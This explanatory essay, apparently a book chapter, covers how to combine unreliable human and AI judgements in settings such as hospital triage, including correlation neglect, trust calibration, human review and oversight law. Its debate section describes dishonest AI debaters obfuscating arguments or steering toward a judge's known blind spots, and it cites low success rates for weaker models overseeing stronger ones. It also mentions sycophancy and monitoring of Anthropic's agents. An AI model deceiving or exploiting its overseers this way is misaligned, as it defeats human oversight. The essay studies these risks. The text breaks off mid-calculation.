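Combining many people's forecasts is the obvious response to unreliable judges, and whether it works depends on what kind of error they make. Suppose that every forecaster's error has a part they all share, *b*, and a part of their own, which averages zero and has a variance of *s*². If the individual parts are independent, the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of

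*b*² + *s*²/*n*

With a shared bias of 10 points and individual errors of about 20, one forecaster's expected squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. Averaging ten forecasters' estimates reduces it to 100 + 40 = 140. Averaging a thousand gives 100.4, because averaging does not reduce the 100 that comes from shared bias.

The 2022 tournament fits this pattern. Taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which means much of the individual error was noise. The median could not correct the errors on the AI questions, because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction. A study of about a million forecasting questions, reported in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), likewise found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some areas with very serious consequences.

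Disagreement among experts is therefore a poor guide to how wrong they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes another LEAP survey, in which the median forecasts of AI progress were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on a hard programming test by 2030. A board that heard only from people who agreed would see less noise, but might have just as much bias.

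Overconfidence is a separate error. Someone can make a good best guess and still be far too sure of it, and averaging guesses doesn't correct that. In the film experiment, people using AI were right on one question in ten but felt about 76% sure.

AI advice can also lead several people to make the same error. Suppose a hospital asks three inexperienced radiologists to rate each mammogram and goes with the majority, and that they err independently of one another once they have seen the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion is right, each radiologist is right 79.7% of the time, and at least two of the three are right 89% of the time. When it is wrong, each is right 19.8% of the time, and at least two are right only 10% of the time. Compared with a single reader, the majority vote is therefore more accurate on most mammograms but less accurate on those the AI gets wrong.

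## How much weight to give an AI system's answer

When a doctor suspects an infection and an AI system reaches the same conclusion from different evidence, the doctor has good reason to be more confident. If the system only read the doctor's notes, its agreement may add almost no evidence. The weight its answer deserves therefore depends on both how accurate the system is and how much the answer adds to what the doctor already knows.

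### Multiplying the odds

The calculation is easiest with odds. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a claim mean a probability of 4/5, or 80%. The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. To update the odds, a person multiplies their starting odds by the strength of each piece of evidence. This works only if the pieces are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use one piece to help predict another.

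*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna et al., 2026) gives the example of a disease that one patient in 1,000 has. A doctor flags 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and an AI system does equally well. Each flag is 70 times as likely for a patient with the disease, so one flag turns odds of 1 to 999 into 70 to 999, a probability of 6.5%. Two independent flags raise the odds to 4,900 to 999, a probability of 83.1%, which might justify a risky treatment that one flag rarely would.

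If the doctor and the system read the same X-ray and always make the same mistakes, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who assumed the flags were independent would calculate 83.1%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Partial overlap in evidence is harder to notice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having an infection before any tests. A blood test favours infection 4 to 1, and a urine test favours no infection 3 to 1. The doctor has seen only the blood test and is 80% confident of infection. The AI system has seen both tests, so it gives odds of 4 to 3 in favour of infection, or 57%.

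A doctor who multiplies the odds from the two opinions gets 4 × 4/3, which is 16 to 3, or 84%. The right answer is 57%, because the system has already counted everything the doctor knows. The doctor becomes more confident because both opinions favour infection, but should have become much less confident, since the system's only new evidence pointed away from infection. Treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence is called correlation neglect.

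The remedy is to divide by whatever the two opinions have in common:

combined odds = person's odds × AI's odds ÷ odds from what they share

For the infection, this gives 4 × 4/3 ÷ 4, or 4 to 3. The starting odds count as shared too. In the rare-disease example, the doctor and the system each start from 1 to 999 and reach 70 to 999. Multiplying their final odds together and dividing by 1/999 gives 4,900 to 999 again. The formula assumes that the evidence they don't share is independent.

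The doctor can't tell from the number alone how much to divide by. A system that had never seen the blood test, but had found some other weak sign of infection, might also give 57%, and then 84% would be the right answer.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both draw on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions. If a textbook is wrong about a disease, a doctor who learned from it and an AI system trained on it may well make the same mistake, even if they have never seen the same patient's chart.

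How much the error matters depends on the decision. If the doctor treats anyone who is more likely than not to be infected, the patient gets the same treatment whether the probability is 57% or 84%. If the treatment is dangerous enough to require 75% confidence, a doctor who estimates 84% when the correct figure is 57% will give it to a patient who shouldn't have it.

### When a more capable AI makes a person less accurate

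Amin and colleagues built a model of correlation neglect in which a person estimates a number, such as how many days a patient will need in hospital. There are many small clues to the number, all of equal quality. The person and the AI each average the clues they have, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate they and the AI are but wrongly treats the two estimates as independent.

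The model measures accuracy by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. If *a* is the AI's precision and *T* is the total precision of the starting knowledge, the person's clues and the AI's clues, then

expected squared error with the AI = 1/*T* + 2 × overlap × *a*/*T*²

The first part is the error there would be if the estimates really were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. Suppose the starting knowledge and the person's clues each have a precision of 1, so the person's error without the AI is 0.500.

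| AI's precision | AI alone | Person with AI, 60% overlap | Person with AI, 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.529 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.496 | 0.544 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.533 |
| 1.1 | 0.476 | 0.460 | 0.529 |

In the last column, improving the AI from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the person less accurate. The better AI has more clues, but the person already knows nine in ten of them and gives those more weight because the AI is better.

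When the person already has 90% of the AI's evidence, it is best to withhold the AI's answer if the AI is less accurate than the person, and to let the AI decide alone if it is more accurate. At 60% overlap, withholding the answer is best only when the AI's precision is below 0.4. Between 0.4 and about 1.2, the person and the AI do best together, and above that the AI does best alone. When the overlap is less than half, even a very weak AI helps.

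A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI than either would alone. In this model, people hinder the AI only because they misuse what it gives them, and training them to notice overlap would help.

The model also treats overlap as fixed for each field, on the assumption that a better AI draws more clues at random from the same pool. That assumption could easily be wrong. For example, a hospital that connected its AI to a new heart monitor would give it clues that no doctor had.

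### When distrust helps

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, covers yes-or-no questions. In its model, people can notice some of the overlap, and there is a second quantity, trust, meaning how much of the proper weight a person gives to the AI's evidence. Someone who gives it half weight treats evidence of 4 to 1 as only 2 to 1, because halving the weight means taking the square root of the odds.

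If people ignore overlap completely, a weak AI harms them when

overlap > 1 − trust/2

Harm begins at 50% overlap with full trust and at 75% with half trust. Distrust therefore protects people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they already know, but it doesn't correct the underlying mistake. In the infection example, a doctor who ignored the AI would still be 80% confident when the right figure was 57%.

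Suppose a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone consults an AI that is right 65% of the time, with 90% overlap. By the model's formulas, the person's accuracy falls to 75.1% with full trust and 75.8% with half trust. The loss is small because double counting often makes people overconfident without changing their yes-or-no answer.

Distrusting a good AI reduces accuracy much more. If the AI is right 89.0% of the time and only 10% of its evidence overlaps with theirs, the same person is right 90.6% of the time with full trust but 85.8% with quarter trust. With quarter trust, they would have done better to let the AI decide.

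Kong and colleagues then estimated overlap and trust from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which paid online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers gave an answer and a confidence level, saw an AI's response and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% before workers saw the AI's response to 82.4% after.

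| AI model | Workers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b (a smaller model) | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Overlap was low, at about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so these workers were far below the level at which AI advice does harm. Overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The results rule out complete correlation neglect, but they can't show how much of the overlap workers noticed.

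The larger problem was that workers trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence only about 28% of its proper weight. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they ended up with its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right chose GPT-4o's 92% of the time and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. But with Llama, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because workers could read Llama's reasoning and spot bad arguments, while the rule used only two numbers.

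The 28% figure probably overstates how unreasonable the workers were. To measure the strength of the AI's evidence, the researchers had each model answer the same question up to 50 times and counted how often it was right. The workers saw only one response, not that count. Some of their apparent distrust may have come from not knowing how often the AI got a particular question right.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

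These results fit a pattern researchers had already found in older systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast:

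| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well are also good at telling when the AI is wrong about it. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews couldn't tell when to overrule the AI, so their involvement made the results worse.

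Their newer analysis covers only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the papers and extract the results, and pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35.

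So far, more capable AI has not closed the gap. But the newer analysis has clear weaknesses. It includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of which probably used models that were out of date by publication. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide for any particular hospital.

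Both analyses are also a little unfair to the pair because they compare it with the better performer in each experiment. That performer may owe some of its lead to luck, and a hospital has to choose between the doctor and the AI before it sees the results.

The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as when a system measures a tumour and a doctor decides what to do about it. The models of overlap would predict this, because each partner contributes something the other lacks. However, experiments with divided tasks may differ from the rest in other ways. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers another explanation for the disappointing results, that people had little chance to learn from experience when to rely on the AI.

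### A case in which nobody knows the system's accuracy

All these calculations need an estimate of how accurate the AI is, and users often don't have one. Suppose a doctor on night duty has one scanner and two patients. The doctor would scan the man with a head injury first, but the hospital's AI system, which runs on a language model, puts the woman with back pain first and explains fluently that her aorta may be torn. The hospital installed the system a month ago, the supplier updated it last week, and nobody has counted how often it is right about patients like these. A scan would settle the question, but the doctor has to choose whom to scan first without that result.

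Philosophers have proposed several standards for trusting an answer like this one.

### Trusting a track record

Computational reliabilism is the view that a person can justifiably believe a computer's result if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if nobody can follow how the computer reached it. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it in 2018 and listed four ways to support a claim that a system is reliable: testing it against known answers, checking that small changes don't greatly alter its results, looking at its past successes and failures, and consulting experts.

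The night doctor has little of this evidence. The supplier's figures come from other hospitals and an earlier version of the system. Even a good local record could mislead, because a system that had ranked 950 out of 1,000 pairs of patients correctly could still have been wrong about all 20 pairs that resembled tonight's.

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) think the theory is on the right track but needs three changes. First, it should assess the reliability of the person and the computer together. They discuss a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A beginner may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same label can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable belief in another.

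Their second change makes the standard depend on the stakes. Someone who remembers that their bank opens on Saturdays can reasonably rely on that memory if being wrong would mean a small fine, but should check the opening hours if being wrong would mean disaster. A system that advises on dangerous decisions therefore needs a better track record than one that recommends films.

The third change Schmidt and Blatt want is for independent certifiers to assess systems, because most users can't do so themselves. The certifiers would have access to a list of the main design choices and the problems the developers expect. They would also assess whether users have had enough training to interpret the results.

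These changes would help the hospital decide whether to install the system. They help the doctor less, because high stakes raise the standard for the doctor's own judgement too. If neither the system nor the doctor meets that standard, someone still has to decide which patient goes first.

The doctor needs to compare the harm that waiting is likely to do to each patient. Suppose that waiting would harm the woman only if her aorta is torn, and would then do her ten times as much harm as it would do the man on average. The doctor should scan her first if the chance of a tear is above 10%, so the system's answer could be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong.

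### Why the usual tests work badly for chatbots

When people don't know a source's track record, they judge the source in other ways. Magnus (2025) examines five of these ways in *On trusting chatbots* and argues that none works well for chatbots.

People often trust a recognised authority, but Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be one because it has no concern for whether its statements are true. People also judge by style, because someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. But a chatbot can write like a physicist whether or not it has the physics right. If Magnus is right, the night doctor shouldn't give the system's answer more weight because it writes well about aortas. A third method is to ask whether the answer is plausible. This can expose nonsense, but a torn aorta is a plausible suggestion and may still be wrong.

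Another method is to test the source on something familiar and then trust it on related questions. Magnus tried this in 2023 with ChatGPT 3.5. It could explain a well-known argument about values in science quite well, but it often gave terrible answers about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, once attributing it to James, Popper and Lewis. The last method is to consult several sources, but asking a second chatbot adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes.

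Magnus's examples come from a much weaker chatbot than today's, and later results have weakened one part of his argument. He says that a chatbot has a model of what people write but no separate model of the world, and he expects this to cause mistakes. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that no human had managed to prove, so even if they lack a separate model of the world, they aren't limited to repeating what people have written.

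Magnus also argues that no single accuracy figure could describe a chatbot, because its answers change with the version, the topic and the wording of the question. This is a good reason to distrust general claims such as "95% accurate". But a hospital can keep the version and wording the same, run the system on a thousand old cases and count the errors. He doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can never deserve trust, and a test like this could plausibly justify trusting one.

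### Reliable but unsafe

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) accepts that generative AI is usually right but argues that trust requires safety as well as reliability, so a good score would not be enough. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to happen. Pritchard would call a parachute reliable but unsafe, and therefore untrustworthy, if it opened 99% of the time but came close to failing on every jump because of a design flaw.

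Pritchard applies the same idea to knowledge. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but doesn't know that it has lost, since a few balls could easily have fallen differently, whereas someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know. Pritchard thinks generative AI resembles the first case because it sometimes invents facts and sources, and readily withdraws them when a user objects. He takes this as a sign that it is indifferent to the truth, unlike a human expert who makes an honest mistake while trying to be accurate.

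On this view, the night doctor can't know that the woman should go first just by trusting the system. Pritchard accepts that the doctor could gain knowledge with the system's help by checking its answer against independent evidence, which is sensible when there is time.

As a guide to action, though, safety seems less important than probability. A skydiver should choose a parachute that nearly fails on every jump but actually fails once in 1,000 over a sturdier one that fails once in 100. Near misses still matter, because they suggest that a slight change in conditions could make failures much more common. A hospital might have the same worry about an AI system that did well in testing but occasionally invents a patient's test result.

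Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, is more concerned about what happens to people who rely on AI that is usually right. Hila argues that language models reliably pass on information that other people have already justified, but don't understand the justification. Users who accept the answers may then stop trying to understand it too. The AI-written proofs also count against this view of language models, but the worry about users is more persuasive. If the doctor scans the woman first without understanding why, the decision may be right, but the doctor won't learn anything from it that helps with the next patient with back pain.

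### Deferring or weighing

Now suppose the hospital has tested the system and found that it ranks patients better than the night doctor does. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) describes two positions on deference that philosophers have carried over from debates about human experts. On the pre-emption view, the doctor should replace their own reasons with the system's verdict. On the total evidence view, the doctor should weigh that verdict along with their other reasons.

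The infection example shows when each is right. The AI had seen everything the doctor had seen, and more, so the doctor should have adopted its 57% and ignored their own 80%. But suppose the doctor has also noticed a rash that isn't in the record and favours infection 2 to 1. The right odds are then 4/3 × 2 = 8/3, or 73%. Complete deference would leave the doctor at 57%. Multiplying all the opinions together, including the doctor's original 4 to 1, would give 32/3, or 91%.

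So weighing is better in principle, as long as the doctor counts only information the system did not have. If the doctor has just noticed that one of the man's pupils has widened, and this is not in the record, it should count in favour of scanning him first. The head injury should not count again, because the system already had that information.

Defenders of pre-emption can reply that people are bad at this in practice. Clinicians who overruled a formula usually did worse than the formula, and the meta-analyses found that when an AI is more accurate than the person using it, the two together tend to do worse than the AI alone. Always deferring might therefore save more patients than weighing carefully, even if doctors would sometimes ignore a widened pupil. But this argument depends on knowing that the system is the better judge, which the night doctor doesn't know.

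Bell proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, without assuming that they have beliefs or intentions, and watching for places where the comparison fails. One is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. If the doctor had typed that the man looked worse and the system had then ranked him first, the ranking might have done little more than repeat the doctor's opinion.

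### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

Most research on AI advice assumes that people should match their trust to how trustworthy the system is. Benk and Sokol argue that this aim makes sense only in small worlds, where people can list the options and outcomes in advance. It requires a correct answer to compare the system's answer with, a standard that stays the same and a fixed set of options. In a large world, all three can be missing. Advice can even change what people want, which changes the standard for judging the advice.

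They also point out that relying on an AI system is only one way to make a decision. People can also follow a rule, take a small step that is easy to reverse, or pick arbitrarily when the options seem equally good. Someone who asks only how far to trust the system is already considering delegating the decision, perhaps without having compared the alternatives.

One reply is that researchers only need a more exact definition of proper reliance, and some have built one from statistical decision theory. Benk and Sokol answer that such definitions take the user's aims and options as given, which is the assumption they question.

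They are right that accuracy is only part of what makes a decision good, but they go too far in restricting calibrated trust to small worlds, where everything that could happen can be listed. Nobody can make such a list for elections or wars, yet forecasters build up records on them that people can use to judge how far to trust the next forecast. This only requires that outcomes eventually arrive and that future questions have some similarity to past ones.

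In the scanner case, the hospital could compare the system's rankings with what later scans revealed, and use the results to decide how much weight to give its answers. But the system only ranks the two patients, so even a doctor who knew exactly how much weight to give its rankings would have to think of other options, such as examining the woman with a portable ultrasound machine or sending one patient to another hospital with a free scanner.

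## Decision procedures for unreliable judges

A hospital's doctors, board and AI system can all make mistakes, but the hospital can choose how to turn their judgements into a decision. Each of the usual procedures protects against only some kinds of error, so the choice depends on which kinds the judges make.

### Averaging several judges

Suppose ten board members each estimate how many minutes the AI system would take off the average wait, and a typical estimate is off by 20 minutes. Averaging works best when errors are independent, but the members have read the same brochure and listened to the same nurses, so when one guesses too high, the others tend to as well. The correlation ρ measures this tendency, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If each error has a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the average of *n* judges is

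σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the errors. This gives *n* terms for single judges, each averaging σ², and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for pairs of judges, each averaging ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the result. More judges shrink only the second part, as the typical error of the average shows when σ is 20:

| Correlation between judges | 3 judges | 10 judges | 1,000 judges |
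|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 14.6 | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 0.8 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 17.9 |

At a correlation of 0.3, adding judges can't bring the typical error below about 11 minutes, and ten judges reduce it less than three independent ones would. The table also leaves out shared bias, which averaging doesn't reduce.

It can therefore help to include a less accurate judge who makes different mistakes. If two judges each have a typical error of 20 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average is typically off by 19. Replacing one of them with a judge whose typical error is 25, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the other's, reduces this to 16. Asking members to write down their estimates before they discuss them also helps, because the first confident speaker then can't sway everyone in the same direction.

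If a hospital runs one AI model ten times on the same chart, its situation is probably close to the one in the bottom row of the table. Averaging the results smooths out differences between runs but doesn't correct anything the model has learned wrongly.

Averaging also requires the judges to be estimating the same quantity. The board can combine forecasts of waiting times. But some members may care more about waiting times and others about whether junior doctors keep their skills, and the midpoint between those positions isn't an estimate of anything.

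### Rules written in advance

A written rule reduces noise in a different way, by making every judge treat the same case alike. One kind is the fast-and-frugal tree, which asks one question at a time and has at least one answer to each question that ends the process. In 1997 Lee Green and David Mehr described a tree for deciding which patients with suspected heart trouble should go to the coronary care unit:

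1. Does the heart trace show a change in the ST segment, a possible sign that the heart muscle is short of blood? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, use an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of five other risk factors? If so, send them to coronary care, and otherwise use an ordinary bed.

A patient with a changed ST segment goes to coronary care even if everything else looks fine. As with take-the-best, later facts can't reverse an earlier answer.

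The order of the exits determines which mistakes the tree makes. This one starts with an exit to coronary care, so it tends to send patients there. Starting with an exit to an ordinary bed would miss more heart attacks but fill fewer specialist beds. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer showed in 2011 that when two trees use the same questions in the same order, the first exit at which they differ determines which one raises the alarm more readily. In their simulations, trees performed best relative to more complex methods when there were fewer than about 80 past cases to learn from.

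Large bank failures are rare too. In *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, Aikman, Galesic, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2021) built a tree for spotting vulnerable banks from figures published before the 2008 financial crisis. The first question is whether a bank's capital is below 4.1% of its total assets. A bank below that line gets a red flag at once, while the others face further questions about their capital at market prices, their borrowing from other financial institutions and their loans relative to their deposits. The Swiss bank UBS had a ratio of 1.7% at the end of 2006, so it failed the first question. The authorities had to rescue it in October 2008.

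The tree flagged 82% of the banks that failed, but also about half of those that survived. Statistical models that caught the same share of failures generally raised more false alarms. If ten banks in 100 were going to fail, the tree would flag about eight of them and 45 of the healthy ones, so only 15% of its flags would be right. That is good enough for deciding which banks to inspect, but far too low for deciding which to close. The tree's cut-offs also come from a single crisis, and a bank that knows them can stay just above 4.1% while making riskier loans.

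A rule also protects people from their own later judgement. A hospital that has spent a year installing a system will find reasons to keep it, so the board could decide before a six-month trial what would make it stop. Suppose it agrees to stop if the system misses two or more heart attacks in any month. If nurses miss one a month on average, and the misses are independent, a system exactly as good as the nurses has an 84% chance of triggering the rule during the trial. Raising the limit to four reduces that to 11%, but a system that misses twice as many heart attacks as the nurses would then have about a 40% chance of passing. Changing the limit makes one error less likely and the other more likely, so the board would need more data to reduce both.

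### Human review of AI answers

Many organisations let an AI system answer first and have a person check it. Suppose that 5% of the answers are wrong and each wrong answer that goes through costs 100. The reviewers catch 40% of the errors, but they also overturn 3% of the correct answers, which costs 100 each time. A review costs 1. For an average answer, review saves

0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2

and costs

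1 + 0.95 × 0.03 × 100 = 3.85

so the hospital would do better without it. Most of the cost comes from reviewers spoiling good answers, because there are 19 of those for every bad one.

The result depends on the assumptions. Review becomes worthwhile if the system is wrong more than 9.3% of the time, or if the reviewers catch more than 77% of its errors. It is also worthwhile if wrongly overturning an answer is much less harmful than missing an error. In an emergency department, moving a healthy patient up the queue may do 10 units of harm, while leaving a dying one at the back does 100. If the wrongly overturned answers are mostly of the first kind, the harm caused by review falls to about 1.29, well below the 2 it prevents.

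Checking only the doubtful answers can help even when the costs are equal. If the hospital can pick out the fifth of answers that contains four-fifths of the errors, 20% of those answers are wrong. Each review then saves 8 and costs 3.4. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested a similar division of labour in fact-checking. They used the AI's ratings where it was confident and people's ratings where it wasn't, which was more accurate than using either alone. Showing people search results also improved their ratings, but showing them the AI's verdict and explanation made them rely too much on the AI.

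Anthropic reviews its own AI agents selectively. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 of them were working at once on its busiest internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor examined each action before the agent took it, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system read the records afterwards and flagged one or two in every thousand. People saw about 50 high-priority cases a week. Some filter was necessary because people could not have read a billion decisions. However, these figures cover only what the filters caught, and estimating how much they missed would require checking a random sample of what they let through.

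### The law on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so the requirement covers systems like the one the hospital board is considering. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already fall under EU safety law.

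Political support for human control extends beyond Europe's product rules. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the UK Prime Minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an agreement covering human oversight.

There are good reasons to give a person the final say. Someone in the room may notice a widened pupil that isn't in the record. A patient who has waited six hours can demand an explanation from a nurse and complain about the answer. If a system starts to fail in a way nobody predicted, somebody needs the authority to turn it off.

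Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they mostly require oversight that people can't provide. The experiments on reliance support him. He also thought the policies could make matters worse by giving governments an excuse to use faulty systems, since a human reviewer seems to guarantee safety and can take the blame. A later experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), tested some of this on about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring and lending decisions with an AI system's advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

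Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and the public would then have a chance to object. The hospital could test the nurses' oversight with little effort by adding deliberately wrong rankings to a practice session and counting how many the nurses catch and how many correct rankings they overturn. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

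Burnham's demand and Green's criticism are less opposed than they look, because people can keep control of a system without approving each of its answers. The arithmetic above counts against having nurses check every ranking, but not against giving the hospital the power to switch the system off, which it would use rarely and based on evidence from many cases. Article 14 requires approval of every answer only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

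### Splitting a question up or arguing both sides

If people can't check an answer as a whole, they may be able to check its parts. A formal proof is the ideal case because a program can check each step. People check steps less dependably. If an argument has 20 parts and a reviewer has a 2% chance of misjudging each one, there is a 33% chance of at least one mistake. A long argument may also have far more parts than anyone has time to read.

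Debate is a way to judge an argument without reading every step. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges. Suppose the first system's argument has 1,024 steps and one is wrong. The opponent says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which is all the judge has to settle. In principle, a judge who could not follow the whole argument can still find out that it fails.

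Debate needs an opponent that can find the mistake. A dishonest debater can make an argument so tangled that neither side can locate its flaw, even when both have good reason to suspect one, and the search may be intractable for an honest opponent. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their version, one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how probable each is, so it doesn't have to point to the flaw. They proved that an honest debater can then win with about as much computing as its opponent uses. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, which roughly means that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, and nobody knows how many real arguments meet this condition.

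In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues measured how often a weaker AI model could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. They set the gap between the models at 400 Elo points, which in chess means the stronger player is expected to score ten points out of eleven. The overseer succeeded 52% of the time in the debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three, one of which involved finding a security hole deliberately placed in a program. Even the success rate in debate would be alarming if a failure could be catastrophic.

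Judges may also be biased. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) had people assess claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI systems or a conversation with one. Debate led to more accurate verdicts overall, including among people who started out wrong. The gain was about 15 percentage points for people who began with mainstream views, but only about 5 for those who began as sceptics.

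Those debaters were not trained to exploit a particular judge's weaknesses, and training could make the problem far worse. Suppose a judge always gets the same 2% of steps wrong, perhaps because the judge, like every nurse in the hospital, underrates stomach pain in elderly patients. An argument of 1,024 steps contains about 20 such steps. If a reviewer checked one step at random, the bias would matter one time in 50. In a debate, a dishonest opponent who knows about the bias can steer towards one of the 20 and win every time. Adding more judges doesn't help if they share the bias. Having the systems argue the case again by a different route might help, since the second argument may not depend on anyone's view of stomach pain. But a clever opponent will look for a weak step there too.

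The board could use debate on the more factual parts of its decision, such as whether the supplier's figures apply to an older population. Two advocates would look for weaknesses that the board's members had missed. Debate couldn't settle how much waiting time the hospital should trade for the skills of its junior doctors, because that disagreement doesn't end in a step that anyone can check.

### Options that survive a mistake

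All these procedures are meant to improve the judgement. Another approach is to choose an option whose outcome will be tolerable even if the judgement is wrong.

Thorstad's *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* argues that this approach suits institutions especially well. An hour's search is worthwhile when buying an orchard but not when buying an apple, so a shopper can sensibly take the first good apple. Institutions usually face decisions more like buying an orchard, and they can pay for research and consultants that a shopper can't. They also decide in groups, which makes Simon's method of satisficing harder, since a board may never agree on what counts as good enough. And evolution hasn't shaped institutions' habits, so there is less reason to assume those habits work.

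Some companies have simple rules. The technology firm Cisco, for example, would buy only companies with at most 75 employees, of whom at least 75% were engineers. But that rule wouldn't make sense for a restaurant chain. Thorstad suggests that more general rules can come from methods for planning under deep uncertainty, where people don't know the probabilities, the outcomes or even how to value them.

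One of his examples is the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which had to plan London's flood defences for the next century. The planners risked leaving historic parts of the city open to flooding if they built the walls too low, and wasting billions of pounds if they built them too high. Climate models couldn't reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. The planners therefore drew up several possible sequences of works and based the choice between them on measurements such as sea level, so that London can raise its defences in stages without having to predict now how high the water will be in 2100.

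The board could compare its own options across a few scenarios, using made-up values:

| Option | System works well | System works until a new disease arrives | System is worse than the nurses | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere | 100 | 20 | −80 | 80 |
| Try it on one ward | 40 | 25 | −10 | 60 |
| Keep the nurses' ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Regret is the gap between an option's value and the best value available in the same scenario. If the system works well, a trial on one ward brings 40 when the best option would have brought 100, so the trial's regret is 60. The trial has the smallest worst-case regret, and the board can see this without agreeing on how probable each scenario is, so members who disagree about the probabilities may still be able to agree on the trial.

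They do have to agree on the values. If −80 were −50, using the system everywhere would have a largest regret of 50 and would be the choice. The list of scenarios matters just as much, and a failure that nobody has imagined won't be on it. That is one reason to prefer an option the hospital can reverse, because the hospital can then respond to a failure it didn't predict.

Waiting for more information can be worth a lot. Suppose that using the system everywhere has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Adopting it now has an expected value of 20. If a three-month trial gave the right verdict 80% of the time, and the board followed it, the expected value would be

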